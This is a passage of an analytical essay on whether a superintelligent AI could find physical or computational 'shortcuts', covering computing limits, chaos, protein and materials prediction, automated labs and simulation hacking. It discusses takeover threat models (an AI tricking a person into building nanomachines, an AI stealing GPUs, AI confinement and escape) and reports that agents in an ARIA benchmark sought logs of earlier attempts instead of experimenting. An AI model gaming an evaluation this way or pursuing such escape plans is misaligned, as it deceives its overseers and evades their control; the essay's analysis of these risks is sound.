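The Core Theory doesn't explain everything. *How many new particles do we need after the Higgs boson?* (2014) counted four observed facts that the Standard Model and general relativity together could not explain. Nobody knows what dark matter is, for example. Physicists also lack a complete quantum theory of gravity, although *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) notes that they have one that works at ordinary energies. The paper also suggests that experiments will probably never reveal the ultimate form of quantum gravity. Effects that no feasible experiment can reach are an unpromising place to look for a shortcut.

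Carroll's everyday conditions don't cover all the conditions a superintelligence could create. It could build particle accelerators, as people have, and the LHC collides protons at about 10^13 eV. But a few energetic collisions would be a useful shortcut only if they started a process that spread by itself, and cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years with no known effect of that kind.

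The magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle, shows how valuable an exception could be. A kilogram of any matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules (its mass times the speed of light squared), roughly a thousand times what the fission of a kilogram of uranium releases. People can't get at most of this energy because protons don't seem to decay. Experiments put their average lifetime above 10^34 years. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that a monopole, an isolated north or south pole that some theories predict, could make the protons it met decay. With a supply of monopoles, people could use any ordinary matter, even gravel, as fuel. But in those theories a monopole has a mass of around 10^25 eV, about a trillion times the energy of an LHC collision, and nobody has found one left over from the early universe. This fits Carroll's argument that an unknown particle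 can have dramatic effects on ordinary matter only if it is too heavy to make or too rare to find.

Carroll also lists ways his starting assumptions could fail. The theorem-like result behind effective field theory assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and a form of locality, meaning that widely separated events don't influence each other. If locality failed, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a human brain produced it and a melon made of the same particles did not. Carroll says that, as far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully, and that there isn't much reason to. A superintelligence looking for exotic arrangements of matter might be more interested. Still, people have made many arrangements that don't occur naturally on Earth, including microchips and gases within a millionth of a degree of absolute zero, and have found no such force.

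### The muon's magnetism as a recent test

For more than two decades, one of the best-known hints of a flaw in the Core Theory came from the muon, a short-lived particle like the electron but about 207 times heavier. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and a number called g describes how strong it is for a given amount of spin. The simplest quantum theory gives g = 2. Other particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise this by about 0.1 per cent, and physicists express the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Unknown particles would contribute too, so a difference between the measured and calculated values could reveal them. For most heavy particles, this contribution grows with the square of the mass of the particle being measured, so the muon is about 43,000 times as sensitive to them as the electron is.

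An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory found a value higher than theory predicted, and the discrepancy grew to about 3.5 standard deviations as theorists improved their calculation. A larger team then repeated the measurement at Fermilab, near Chicago. It sent muons round a magnetic ring seven metres in radius, where their spins turn slightly faster than their direction of travel. The difference between the two rates gives a. To keep the team from steering towards an expected answer, physicists outside the collaboration set a hidden error in its clock frequency and revealed it only at the end.

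In *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025) combined the result of the full experiment with the Brookhaven data and obtained a = (116,592,071.5 ± 14.5) × 10^-11. The standard prediction from 2020 was 116,591,810 ± 43 in the same units, according to *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025). The gap is 5.8 standard deviations, and particle physicists normally claim a discovery at five.

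By then, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) had raised the prediction to 116,592,033 ± 62. The measured value is now 38 ± 63 higher, so there is no sign of a conflict.

The change came from the hardest part of the calculation, which concerns short-lived particles that are affected by the strong force. In 2020 theorists worked out this part from measurements of what electrons and positrons produce when they collide. Then a Russian experiment, CMD-3, got results so different from earlier ones that the theorists could no longer combine the data sensibly. Meanwhile, other groups had learned to calculate this part directly from the equations of the strong force by simulating them on a grid of points in space and time. Aliberti and colleagues adopted the results of these simulations.

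The Core Theory passed this test, but the headline numbers make the result look more decisive than it is. The new prediction is less precise than the old one, and most of the older collision data still imply a discrepancy. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, describe the measurement as fully agreeing with theory but say that a firm comparison must wait until someone explains why the two prediction methods disagree.

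For shortcuts, the size of the discrepancy between the muon's measured and predicted magnetism matters more than whether it was real. A new effect that explained all of it would have changed the muon's magnetism by less than three parts in a billion, and a muon at rest lasts about two millionths of a second. The discovery would have been among the most important in physics for decades, but it might have had no practical use.

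### Known laws with unknown consequences

The muon also shows how hard it can be to work out what known laws imply. Specialists spent years calculating one of its properties, and the anomaly most likely arose because they got part of the calculation wrong.

The problem is far worse for many particles together. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) remarks that calculating large-scale behaviour from the lower-level theory is usually much harder than using a theory made for the larger scale, and sometimes nearly impossible. A general quantum description of just 300 two-state particles needs 2^300 numbers (about 2 × 10^90), more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered that certain copper-oxide ceramics conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures. Physicists had known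 the laws governing the electrons in those ceramics for decades, but none had predicted the effect, and they still don't agree on how it works.

Carroll's argument therefore gives very little reason to rule out shortcuts that are unnoticed consequences of known laws, such as Nielsen's example of public-key cryptography. Materials, catalysts, organisms and algorithms that nobody has thought of would still be compatible with the Core Theory.

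Known laws limit what such discoveries could achieve. No chemical explosive will match a nuclear bomb of the same weight, because chemical bonds store far too little energy. But these laws leave room for a cheaper way to enrich uranium, because the minimum energy needed to separate isotopes is tiny compared with what today's plants use. So we can often judge whether a particular shortcut is possible by comparing its intended effect with the energy and forces available, even without knowing the method.

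### What physics allows a computer to do

Physics also limits the computer that would search for shortcuts. As noted earlier, erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, the Landauer limit, because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0, whether it was 0 or 1, the difference between the two cases has to remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules, as heat.

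Refrigerating the chip does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. It lowers T for the chip, but even a perfect refrigerator needs energy to pump the heat out into the warm room, and the total is still kT ln 2 with T at room temperature. To use less, the computer would have to be somewhere naturally cold, such as deep space.

Rolf Landauer showed that the limit applies only to operations that lose information, correcting the mathematician John von Neumann's guess that every logical step uses at least this much energy. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone can recover the input from the output, and the operation has no minimum energy use. An AND operation loses information, because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It takes three bits and flips the third only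 if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could carry out any computation in reversible steps like this.

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by not erasing information. In principle, the machine can recover the energy it uses for each step. In practice, it needs extra memory for intermediate results and has to run slowly to keep friction-like losses small. Correcting errors also requires erasing information, so each correction still dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy.

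Energy also limits how fast a computer can run. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state (ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π). A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each has less energy and runs more slowly.

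In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. This figure assumes perfect control over matter at more than half a billion degrees, in a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The computer would also have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations, and removing even those errors would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. For ordinary matter that stores one bit per atomic nucleus, Lloyd's estimate is about 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* takes gravitational effects into account and lowers the higher of these limits by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial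 computing.

Physics also limits memory. Jacob Bekenstein argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. If it held more, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe. The argument assumes that the second law of thermodynamics also covers black holes, which most physicists believe but nobody has tested directly. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's more detailed estimate for his computer is only about 2 × 10^31 bits, so the Bekenstein bound isn't what limits memory in this case.

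### Computers that become black holes

Roberts uses black holes to argue more simply that nobody can have unlimited computation. If someone keeps adding processors of the same density to a pile, its mass grows in proportion to the number of processors, N, but its radius grows only as the cube root of N. A black hole forms when an object's mass is too great for its radius, so a large enough pile must collapse into one. Roberts calculates that this would happen at roughly 10^37 GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems.

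A pile of that size would weigh more than 100 million Suns, so its builder would run out of material long before gravity became a problem. Roberts knows this and also considers limits that would be reached sooner. He estimates that only five tenfold increases in cost would take a billion-dollar computer to about $100 trillion, the world's annual output. He cites estimates that engineers can shrink silicon transistors only by another factor of four before heat causes errors. Signals also take time to cross a large machine. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and a three-gigahertz processor goes through 10,000 cycles in that time.

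These nearer limits are mostly assumed limits in the sense used earlier, because they depend on silicon, today's prices and current ways of dividing up a computation. A superintelligence might change all three. The black-hole limit would still hold, but it is too remote to constrain anyone in practice.

### Are the ceilings too high to matter?

One objection is that a limit of 10^50 operations a second doesn't constrain anything people worry about, and Roberts largely concedes it. He thinks physical limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to those who expect an extremely transformative technology. He also notes that humans do science without GPUs.

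Even the much stricter Landauer limit would allow computing far more efficient than today's. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) assume that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 arithmetic operations. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, so a one-gigawatt data centre could perform that many operations in under two minutes. At their estimate of the Landauer limit, it could do so about 30,000 times a second.

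The physical limits on computation rule out trying every possible design, so any searcher would need to know where to look. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations so far, and a design with only 400 yes-or-no choices has more variants than that.

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated how far AI could improve before it came close to physical limits. They measure the room for improvement in effective compute, which counts a tenfold gain in software efficiency as the same as ten times more hardware. Their estimates, which they describe as rough, are about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for software and about 6 for chip technology before it nears the Landauer limit.

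The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, and Davidson and colleagues assume that one low-precision arithmetic operation erases about ten bits. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude better than today's chips. Current types of chip seem able to achieve only about two of those orders of magnitude, while reversible computing might exceed all 6.5. Producing more chips could increase total computing power by another five orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth, and nine more with all the energy of the Sun.

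The software estimate is much less secure. Davidson and colleagues guessed that training GPT-6, a model that OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29 operations, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning. They then added between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude because a machine could have better training data than a person and better algorithms than the brain. The total is between 9 and 17 orders of magnitude, so the top estimate is 100 million times the bottom one, and 13 is the midpoint. The calculation uses no law of physics, so 13 is not a limit in the same sense as the number for chips.

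### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for GPU computing, argues there is much less room than this. In his view, evolution has already brought the brain close to what physics allows for its energy budget. He thinks even the slowness of neurons is efficient, because it lets the brain make full use of an enormous memory on about 20 watts. He therefore rejects the idea that an AI slightly smarter than humans could quickly make itself vastly more intelligent on the computers it already has.

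The Landauer limit seems to contradict him. If a lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations over about 30 years, the brain performs some 10^15 operations a second, or 5 × 10^13 per joule at 20 watts. This is about five times better than Forethought's figure for today's chips, but more than half a million times worse than its figure for the Landauer limit.

Cannell answers that the Landauer limit leaves out most of what a real computer has to do. A switch, for example, needs an energy barrier of about 35 kT, some 50 times the Landauer minimum, if thermal noise is to flip it wrongly only once in 10^15 operations. Sending signals along wires takes more energy still, and a brain or a chip consists largely of wiring. These are good reasons to think that ordinary designs can't get close to the limit. It is harder to say whether they account for nearly all of the gap, because nobody knows how many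 basic operations the brain's work requires.

Several critics replied that a superintelligence wouldn't need to be more efficient than a brain because it could be bigger. A human skull has to fit through a birth canal and the brain has to run on food, but a data centre can draw a gigawatt, enough to power 50 million human brains. One critic made the comparison with nuclear bombs, which are dangerous even though they use their fuel far less efficiently than an antimatter bomb would.

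Cannell accepts that AI can surpass humans, but he doubts that it can do so in a sudden leap. An AI that wants ten times as many GPUs has to buy, rent or steal them, and he considers each of these too slow or too unrealistic. Otherwise it would need either enormous improvements in software or a completely new way to make chips, such as advanced nanotechnology, which he thinks can't be much more efficient than biology. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly an AI could build more hardware or find better algorithms. Even if Cannell is right about the brain, a superintelligence that took twenty years to arrive could still have far more computing power than every human scientist combined.

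## The case that prediction and experiment cost too much

Even if physics permits a cheap way to enrich uranium, somebody has to find it. Some sceptics accept that the known laws of physics have many consequences nobody has noticed, but doubt that a superintelligence could find the useful ones just by thinking. Thinking would be easy for such a system, so the dispute is about what thinking can't replace.

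### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If someone measures the starting state with an error δ, the error after a time t is about δe^(λt). The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, describes how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest value the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

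T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better instruments extend it slowly. Measuring a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon. If errors double every two days, this is about 20 days, and the next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20.

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated the horizon for a ball bouncing between three round posts on a frictionless table. Each post has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between posts is 5 cm. Suppose two balls approach a post on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the post is curved, they hit it at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2d/R (in radians). When they reach the next post, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times d.

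An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 m, therefore grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces (5^12 × 10^-10 m). That is more than a post's radius, so nobody could tell whether the ball would hit the next post. Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and aiming a thousand times more accurately extends the prediction by only about four bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond 12 bounces, however good its simulations and equipment.

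Heninger treats the width of an atom as a quantum limit on aiming the ball, which is too strict for something so heavy. The uncertainty principle would allow an 80-gram ball to be aimed about ten million times more precisely. But the number of predictable bounces grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so this would add only about ten bounces, and the random motion of atoms in the posts would probably make the forecast fail sooner.

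In their essay on the same subject, Heninger and Johnson conclude that a superintelligence would not be omniscient. They think some human behaviour may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods. They accept that a superintelligence could often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often the ball would leave on each side.

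### Weather forecasts by AI

For the weather, the formula probably overestimates the gain from better measurements. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so smaller errors also grow faster. In idealised turbulence, an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63 per cent of the time. If halving the scale of the smallest errors adds a day to the forecast, the next halving adds 0.63 days and the one after that 0.4 days. The total gain cannot exceed 2.7 days, even with almost perfect measurements. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and many have believed that it limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks.

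AI models now forecast the weather better than earlier theory suggested was possible. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that they learn from about 40 years of weather records, while one older estimate was that forecasting would require 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. A neural network instead learns general rules, and can apply what it learned in one region to similar weather in another. The 10^30 years were an assumed limit that depended on the search method.

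The AI models did not overcome chaos, however. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that these models lack the butterfly effect, and traced both this and the models' accuracy to training data that leave out small, fast events. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, networks trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as networks trained on everything. Similarly, a version of the Pangu-Weather model with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps. The coarser models seem to learn the average effect of small events without the errors that come from following each one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also miss the rapid early growth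 of very small errors.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge the two-week limit more directly in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of an AI model, GraphCast, until its output matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for at least 33 days. Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing what happened later. In a different AI model, the same starting conditions reduced the error by at most 21 per cent, so much of the adjustment probably made up for faults in GraphCast. And if such models lack the butterfly effect, a 33-day horizon in one of them is poor evidence for the same horizon in the real atmosphere.

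### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger observes that professional pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. Instead of trying to predict 12 bounces, they catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that they know will return it. Critics on the forum LessWrong answered that this undermines his argument about skill. A good player can keep a ball in play for a very long time, so being unable to predict its path does little to limit the score.

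Someone who can correct the ball's path at every bounce needs to predict only one bounce ahead. If they measure its position to a tenth of a millimetre, the error at the next post is about half a millimetre, and they can then measure and correct again. According to control theory, they need at least log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. The ball's sensitivity to small changes even helps them, because a tiny push now has a large effect later. Engineers already use fast feedback to hold the unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors without predicting each particle's path.

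Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, tried this approach on a simulated storm. Every hour for three days, their program took imperfect measurements of the storm and ran 100 slightly different one-hour forecasts. The program used the differences between the forecasts to work out where removing a little water vapour near the sea surface would weaken the storm most. The best places were about 250 km from the centre. The storm weakened in every experiment except the one that confined the changes to the smallest area.

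Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But it would have to cut evaporation by 25 to 50 per cent, in a different place each hour, and Sawada and colleagues don't claim that anyone could do this in practice. Their controller also had dense measurements and used the same weather model that generated the storm, so the test didn't include errors in the model of the atmosphere.

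A controller doesn't always have to intervene continuously. *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow* (Farazmand and Sapsis, 2019) presents one that acts only when it predicts that an extreme event is about to happen.

Steering answers much of the argument from chaos, but the agent needs sensors, some way to act and continuing contact with the system, and other agents may be pushing in the opposite direction. A secret plan that must run for months without correction is much more vulnerable to chaos than one the agent can keep adjusting. A way to stop hurricanes that requires a fleet of ships to move every hour may work but be too expensive to count as a shortcut.

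### Calculations that would take too long

Even with perfect measurements, working out what the laws imply can take too long, because an exact quantum description grows exponentially with the number of particles. For electrons, it includes a number for every combination of their positions. With ten grid points along each dimension, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 1,000^28, or 10^84, combinations.

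Many planning and design problems are NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for one of them would give efficient methods for a huge family of problems whose answers are easy to check. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Nobody knows an efficient method that always gives the exact answer, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. Quantum computers should help simulate electrons, but few experts expect them to solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

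The computational physicist who blogs as titotal uses band gaps to illustrate how quickly computing time grows with the number of electrons, N. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Physicists can't solve the exact equation for most materials, so they use approximations. One common method treats the electrons as if they were part of a uniform gas, and its running time grows as N³. A more accurate method, called GW, grows as N⁴. In titotal's example, going from 100 electrons to 10,000 increases the running time on a supercomputer from a minute to two years for the first method, and from 100 minutes to 19,000 years for GW.

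The method that needs less computation often underestimates the band gap by half or more. In a 2006 comparison, even a full GW calculation was off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. titotal concludes that no existing method can guarantee an error below 1 per cent for every material. A superintelligence might find a better method, but mathematics limits the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, and nobody can assume that this limit allows the accuracy a plan needs.

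Nobody has shown that it falls short either. Worst-case results are also weak evidence about particular cases. For the round-trip problem, if the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour, one method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. By 2006 researchers had found the exact shortest route through 85,900 points.

Someone looking for a shortcut needs one material that works, not the correct band gap of every material. Physicists already search this way, using a rough calculation to reject most candidates, applying slower methods to the rest and making the last few in a laboratory.

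### AlphaFold as a test of approximation

Several of titotal's critics pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. An exact quantum calculation for a whole protein is infeasible, and even some highly simplified versions of the folding problem are NP-hard. Yet in a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

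AlphaFold succeeded on natural proteins, not on the worst cases. Natural proteins are unusually easy to predict because evolution favoured those that fold quickly and reliably. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. So although it is good evidence that approximation can replace an impossible calculation, it gives little support to the idea that thought can replace experiment.

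AlphaFold still fails on some important questions. It often shows one shape for a protein that switches between several, and it doesn't reliably predict how a single mutation changes a protein's stability. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the amino acids in a protein's binding site so that a drug molecule should no longer stick there. AlphaFold 3 and similar systems often put the molecule in the same place anyway, which suggests they had learned familiar patterns more than the forces involved.

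Designing new proteins has become much easier, but designers still have to test them. In June 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported that it had tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets, and that at least one bound to its target for half of them. Older methods often screen many thousands or millions of candidates. Testing only 20 is a great improvement, although binding is only the first thing an antibody drug has to do.

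Progress on materials is similar. In 2025 Microsoft described MatterGen, an AI system that proposes crystals with requested properties. Researchers asked for a material with a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, made one of the proposed crystals and measured 169. The same year Microsoft presented Skala, which uses a neural network to improve the standard approximation for electrons. It predicted the energies of small molecules with about the accuracy chemists want, using roughly as much computation as simpler methods. This shows that the old trade-off between accuracy and speed can be improved, but predicting these energies is much easier than predicting the band gap of an arbitrary crystal.

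titotal applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI orders proteins by post and has an unsuspecting person mix them into a tiny factory. The AI would have to predict not only how each protein folds but also how they work together, how the factory builds a better one, and how the products behave in billions of different human bodies. If it couldn't calculate one of these steps well enough, the plan would fail unless it could experiment. Critics replied that an AI would choose a plan that avoided the hard calculations, or use known toxins instead of inventing new ones. This is a good reply for someone who fears an AI takeover, but it gives up the claim that the AI could design the exotic machinery without testing it.

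### What could anyone learn from a falling apple?

Unlimited computation would not supply missing facts. Suppose an AI has to guess a password from a chat with the person who chose it, and the password is the name of their first cat. If nothing in the chat is correlated with the cat's name, no amount of analysis will reveal it. (A sensible AI might look for a flaw in the software that checks the password instead.)

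Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people greatly underestimate how much an intelligent observer could learn from very little data. In his story *That Alien Message*, a world full of Einsteins notices stars flickering once a second in a pattern that encodes a picture of about four million bits. The next picture arrives ten years later. People need only a handful of pictures to work out the physics of the universe the pictures come from. They eventually learn enough to trick its slow-witted inhabitants into mixing some vials to build nanomachines there.

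Yudkowsky then claims that in our own world, a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one. It might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. He accepts that each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but argues that the number of bits is not the obstacle. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, while the equations of general relativity would fit in a few thousand.

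titotal replies that almost none of those bits are about gravity between masses. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple by roughly a billionth of a metre, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The video would show both apples falling side by side and not towards each other, which on its face counts against the idea that masses attract. Explaining it with Newton's law requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture.

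In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured gravitational attraction in a laboratory with specially built equipment, including lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance inside a closed box that kept out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's took even more precise observations. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1919 they photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to check whether its gravity bent their light by the 1.75 arcseconds Einstein predicted. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of the apple and grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

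Much of this disagreement depends on what "considering a hypothesis" means. One of titotal's rival explanations for the falling apple is that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. Einstein's path to general relativity began with almost the same idea, that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. An observer with vast computing power might well include general relativity in a long list of possibilities, but it would have no good reason to act on it. Building the story's nanomachines requires knowing which possibility is true.

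As titotal concedes, a real AI would not have to work out general relativity from an apple, since it could read about it on Wikipedia. Whether it could find shortcuts depends on whether it could go beyond what people have already measured.

### Which discoveries needed new experiments?

Public-key cryptography needed no experiments, and the same is true of most mathematics and many algorithms. General relativity needed surprisingly few. By 1907 physicists already had good evidence that everything falls at the same rate, and they had been puzzled for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein finished the theory in 1915, before the eclipse observations that convinced many others. A superintelligence with a library from 1907 could plausibly have developed the theory much faster.

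Nuclear fission is a more mixed case, because a better thinker could perhaps have predicted it without an experiment. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium after bombarding uranium with neutrons, and could hardly believe it. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result within weeks, using a model of the nucleus that physicists already had. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that heavy nuclei might break into large pieces, but almost nobody took her seriously.

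But a bomb also depended on how many neutrons each fission releases, and no theory of the time could give that number reliably. Physicists measured it in 1939 and found that it was more than two. The hydrogen bomb test of 1954 was much stronger than expected because its designers had treated lithium-7, most of the lithium in the bomb, as nearly inert. They knew the relevant laws well enough but were wrong about how that nucleus behaved. The copper-oxide superconductors also came from experiments, not theory.

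Prediction often fails even in fields with excellent simulations. This weakens the argument, made by people who expect rapid progress, that a clever designer would choose designs it can predict, as engineers do when they use well-tested steel instead of an untested alloy. In a 2024 industry survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only 14 per cent of custom chip projects succeeded with the first chips they manufactured. Many of the failures came from mistakes in logic or changed specifications, which a superintelligence might avoid, so the failure rate overstates how much of the trial and error comes from physics.

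### Automated laboratories

Robots could speed up experiments, but the experiments would still be necessary and their results would still need reliable interpretation. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, with software choosing the recipes. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had misinterpreted the X-ray patterns that identify a crystal.

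In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of producing a test protein fell by 40 per cent. A human team could hardly have run so many reactions by hand in the same time, but GPT-5 still needed them to make a useful improvement to a known process.

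A separate question is whether AI can discover unfamiliar laws by experiment. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, describes a test of this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its staff built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An AI agent had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out each world's rules.

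GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology and genetics worlds. The scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because ARIA counted the best of three attempts and didn't penalise wrong rules. Even so, newer models did much better than those from six months earlier, and they couldn't have recalled the answers from a textbook. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA blocked their access.

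Simulated instruments give an answer at once, never break and don't need supplies. In a real laboratory, bacteria take at least several minutes to divide, and making an advanced chip takes months. Robots can run thousands of tests side by side, but they can't do the second round before they have the results of the first. Ten rounds of three months each take two and a half years, however quickly the AI thinks between them. A better thinker could reduce the ten rounds to three, or find a faster test, but it would still need the materials. An AI with a new idea for enriching uranium would have to try it on uranium, which a robotic laboratory doesn't make any easier to get.

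## The case that reality is a program with flaws

Some people mean "cheat codes in reality" literally. They argue that if the world is a computer simulation, its program may contain flaws, and someone who found one might be able to do things that the laws of physics seem to forbid. Carroll's argument against unknown forces would then be weaker, because he assumes that the same laws hold everywhere, while a program can work normally almost all the time and fail in one unusual situation.

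In 2003, Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason for taking seriously the idea that reality is a program. He argued that at least one of three claims is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, the survivors almost never run many, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If the first two are false, simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, and nobody can tell from their own experience which group they belong to. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom gives the third claim a "substantial probability" but no number, because he sees no strong evidence for or against any of the three.

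### Yampolskiy's search for exploits

The computer scientist and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy leaves open whether we live in a simulation and asks whether we could escape from one. He argues in *Hacking the Simulation* (2022) that most known software has bugs, so a simulated universe should have some that its inhabitants could exploit. People may not be clever enough to find them, but a superintelligence might be. Yampolskiy is mainly interested in escaping to the world outside, but a shortcut around physical limits would require only some control over what the program does inside the simulation.

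Yampolskiy also argues from the difficulty of confining AI. Many researchers doubt that people could keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer forever, and a simulated universe would be another form of confinement. He concludes that either the AI can break out of the universe, perhaps taking us along, or secure confinement is possible. But he concedes that confinement may work only when whoever imposes it is more intelligent than the AI. In that case, the simulators could confine both us and our AI, even though we couldn't confine the AI.

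His main example from games is the trick that lets players run their own code in *Super Mario World*. In 2016 a player known as SethBling used it to enter a simple version of the game *Flappy Bird* by hand in under an hour. Yampolskiy suggests that an intelligent enough Mario could have done this from inside the game. However, the people who worked out the trick could read the game's code and watch the console's memory, which Mario can't do. Yampolskiy himself notes that researchers who applied standard scientific methods to an Atari console running *Donkey Kong* learned very little about how it worked.

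The robotics researcher Hans Moravec imagined in 1988 how the inhabitants of a simulation might escape it. His story takes place in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours. Intelligent beings evolve there and notice that a cell occasionally breaks the rules, because the computer's memory is overheating. They find that errors in distant places are correlated, which helps them map the computer. They then arrange cells to spell out a message on the programmer's screen, and he lets them out. Even in the story, the flaw gives them only information, and they need the programmer's help to escape. Yampolskiy found that almost all the escapes in the literature depend on help from outside.

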